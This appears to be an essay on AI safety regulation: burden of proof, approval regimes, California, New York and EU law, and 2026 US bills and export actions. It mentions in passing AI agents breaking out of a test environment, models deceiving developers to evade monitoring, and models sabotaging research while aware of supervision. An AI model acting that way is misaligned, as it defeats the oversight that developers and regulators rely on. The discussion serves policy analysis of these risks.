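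Tobacco is a poor match in another way. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking Congress to wait for evidence it already had. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Climate change is a closer match. In 1990 the United Nations' scientific panel on climate expected unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take a decade or more. The uncertainty was partly real, but waiting still did harm because the gases were building up in the atmosphere.

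The comparison helps most with the question of who had the information. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company play down the dangers of smoking and later turned against the company. Green called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". That is true when a product can stay on sale until someone proves it harmful, but not when a company must prove a product safe before selling it.

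*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues also found that five of them had ties to AI businesses that the article did not list. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing, without naming them. Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't make the argument about highly committal rules wrong. Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies do not all oppose regulation. In a September 2026 essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, US senator Schiff (2026) described the biggest ones as "clamoring for regulation". They now compete over what the rules should be.

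### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

Some people want a regulator like the FDA to approve each advanced model before release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what such a system would need. It defines *approval regulation* as requiring a company to test its product and having a regulator use the results to decide whether the company can go further. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Drug companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they need its permission, and they try to keep its trust because most of their profits depend on new drugs that it has yet to approve.

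AI companies also depend on their newest products, so this incentive might work on them too. Other conditions that make drug approval possible are harder to reproduce:

| What approval needs | Drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | A molecule stays the same | Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| A responsible company | One company submits the application | One company may build the model and many others may adapt it |
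| Measurable harms | Doctors have studied injuries such as liver damage for decades | Some of the feared harms have never happened |
| Visible tests | The regulator knows about each trial | A company can run tests that no outsider sees |
| Visible development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell openly | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing, but modifying a model may not |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two most serious obstacles. In May 2022, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish tests after approval. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

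The other difference is that regulators know roughly what can go wrong with a drug and can estimate how often it will. With AI, experts may be able to name a danger but not give its probability, or may fail to imagine it at all. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested whether financial institutions could survive bad conditions, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers who try to make an AI model misbehave are similarly limited to the scenarios they think of.

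This is a strong argument against asking a company to prove its model safe in every respect, but a weaker one against letting a regulator veto a model over a few named dangers. Since Carpenter and Ezell wrote, AISI has shown that it can determine within weeks whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and a regulator could base a decision on that finding. Drug regulators have also stopped harms they did not foresee, as Kelsey did with thalidomide, although regulators can't count on such luck.

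Blocking a drug's release usually prevents it from harming the public, but an AI model can be dangerous before it is released. Someone could steal it, or it can break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did. To address those dangers, regulators would need authority over training, testing or a company's own use of the model, where they can see even less.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with only the power to remove products already on sale, and Congress added advance review in stages as the science of clinical trials improved. AI law could likewise begin with registration, observation of tests and incident reports, and add a veto as measurement improves. Computing suppliers could help officials spot unreported training runs. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach has a serious flaw, because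 drug law advanced largely in response to disasters, and society might not be able to recover from the first AI disaster.

### Laws already in force

Legislators have mostly started with the requirements Carpenter and Ezell would expect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in state and international rules that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

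California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

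SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable risk. A company could publish a policy of releasing models whenever the chance of harm is below 20%, follow it, and comply. If it published a limit of 5% and then released a model with a 14% chance of harm, it could be penalized. The law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable, but may also encourage it to promise less. Publishing the policy offsets this only if customers, investors or legislators care what is in it.

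New York considered both substantive and process rules in a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill.

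The EU's AI Act imposes more duties. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can still sell the model without prior approval.

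Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can restrict or recall a model. As in the Pfizer ruling on farm antibiotics, officials need adequate evidence of danger but not proof of harm. A company that has assessed its model badly is already in breach, so the Commission may be able to act without first establishing how dangerous the model is.

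### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States had no federal licensing law in June 2026, but the government took two models off the market anyway. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

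Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. The department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Mills, the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days.

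Emergency action can be reasonable, because officials may learn of a danger they cannot discuss publicly, and a company can restore a model more easily than the public can recover from an attack. But the department had published no standard for deciding when a safeguard was too weak. Researchers eventually find ways around most safeguards, so the same finding could justify withdrawing almost any model or none. Anthropic's competitors could not tell how to avoid the same treatment.

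Holding the hypothetical company's model back for 19 days would cost about $2.1 million and, at a 14% chance of harm, prevent about $0.7 million of expected damage. The suspension would therefore be a mistake if nothing changed during it. But if it made the company add the $1 million filter it would otherwise have refused to add, the public and the company together would be more than $4 million better off over a year, even after the cost of the suspension. A published standard might have led the company to add the same filter without the suspension.

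In August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. An October article in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. If so, the company carried the burden of proof without knowing what standard it had to meet, and release could become prohibited by default overnight.

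### The FRONTIER Act

Several proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement, but none had become law as of early December 2026. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they turned the draft's rules for advanced AI into a bill in seven weeks.

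The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would impose many duties similar to California's and require annual audits of whether a company follows its own framework. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even if it caused no harm. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

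The most important addition applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a government-licensed private assessor, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The assessor would report to the government at least every six months and examine the company's internal use of its models as well as its releases.

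Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Because this test compares expected gains and losses, an assessor would not need proof that the model is dangerous.

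However, a model can pass this comparison while lacking a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose every dollar figure in the hypothetical company's case were 20 times as large, so that the possible damage reached the bill's scale. The model would be worth $800 million a year to its users and have a 14% chance of doing $2 billion of damage, which is an expected damage of $280 million. It would pass without any safeguards because its benefits outweigh its risk, even though a $20 million filter would prevent $140 million of that expected damage. The bill would work better if it also required any safeguard whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

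The assessors would face conflicting incentives. An assessor would have a reason to be lenient, because the company chooses and pays it. It would also have a reason to be strict, because the government could revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a fix. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the arrangement because nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing, and a paid profession of assessors might develop the missing science. This is plausible, but assessors would have to certify models before that science exists.

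The July text also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models could fall outside the law. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

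### Prior approval, government testing and court orders

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would change the default the most. Hashim and colleagues report that it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the assessments. The bill would give companies a statute to consult, although Hashim and colleagues point out that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

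Approval would have to be quick, or allow limited access while the assessment continued. For the hypothetical company, even the better study justified delaying release only if it finished within about 46 days. An office that took six months to decide could do more harm than a mediocre test would prevent. If a company planned to publish its model's weights, though, approval would have to come first, because it would be useless afterwards.

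The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

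Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities. They say its largest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of security task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. The emergency power to stop a model would take effect almost immediately, but until the other measures began, the government would have few of the bill's routine tests to help it decide when to use that power.

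In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would put a much heavier burden on the government. The Next Web reported that month that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

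A court hearing would protect companies from the kind of unexplained order that Anthropic received in June, but the word "imminent" is a problem. The July FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a court might apply a similar meaning. An attack could still be a year away on the day before a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, even though the chance to prevent it is about to disappear. A better test would be whether waiting would remove the government's last good opportunity to act. Judges would also need to decide how probable the harm must be. If they required it to be more likely than not, the government would lose a case where the chance of harm was 14%, however large the harm.

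The proposals divide the burden of proof as follows, with existing law and the June letter for comparison:

| Rule | Who must provide the evidence | What the evidence must show | While the matter is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Developer | It has a published safety framework and follows it | On sale |
| EU AI Act, general duties | Developer | It has assessed and reduced systemic risks | On sale |
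| EU AI Act, to require safeguards | European Commission | Serious and substantiated concern | On sale |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer and its assessor | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | On sale |
| MONITOR Act | Developer, through an independent assessor | The model qualifies for approval | Off the market |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, with government evaluators | The model meets government standards | Government tests it before release and may block it |
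| Anthropic's draft | Government | Imminent catastrophic risk, in court | On sale |
| Export letter of June 2026 | Company seeking a licence | No published standard | Off the market |

Congress must also decide whether states can set stricter rules than federal law. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override made the draft as a whole do more harm than good. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September also combined an override of state laws with a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws too, though the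 company promised to rewrite that part. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all leave stronger state laws in place.

A single national rule is cheaper to follow, and 50 different approval systems would be unworkable. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that different rules in different places are a kind of experiment. If New York gets better incident reports with its 72-hour deadline than California does with 15 days, Congress can learn from that. Overriding state laws makes most sense once Congress has good reason to think its own rule is better.

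### What 60 to 90 days could reveal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants outside testing and wants the government to be able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

Some questions could be answered in 60 days. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and confirmed that it was only 25 days later. Skilled attackers could spend several weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards. An eight-week biology trial would just fit, but only if the researchers had already recruited the participants and prepared the laboratory, and the company accepted preliminary results. Effects on jobs or education would not appear in that time.

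The wait is mainly for finding out whether a company can trust the model with its own research, and the evidence on that would probably stay incomplete. If the company gave the model 10,000 research tasks under close supervision and found no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a month would sabotage about 300 of them. This upper limit would be even less reliable if the model could tell that it was being supervised. In 90 days, the company could learn whether sabotage is common, whether its monitoring catches sabotage planted by testers, and whether it can shut the model down and undo its work.

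These results would justify the wait only if they could change what happens next. If a company waited 90 days and then carried on regardless, the delay would give others time to prepare but would not make the research itself safer. The American drug law of 1938 had a similar waiting period of 60 days, and thalidomide stayed off the market because Kelsey could keep asking for more evidence when the period ran out. Amodei's wait would likewise need tests named in advance and someone outside the company who could extend it if the results were bad or missing.
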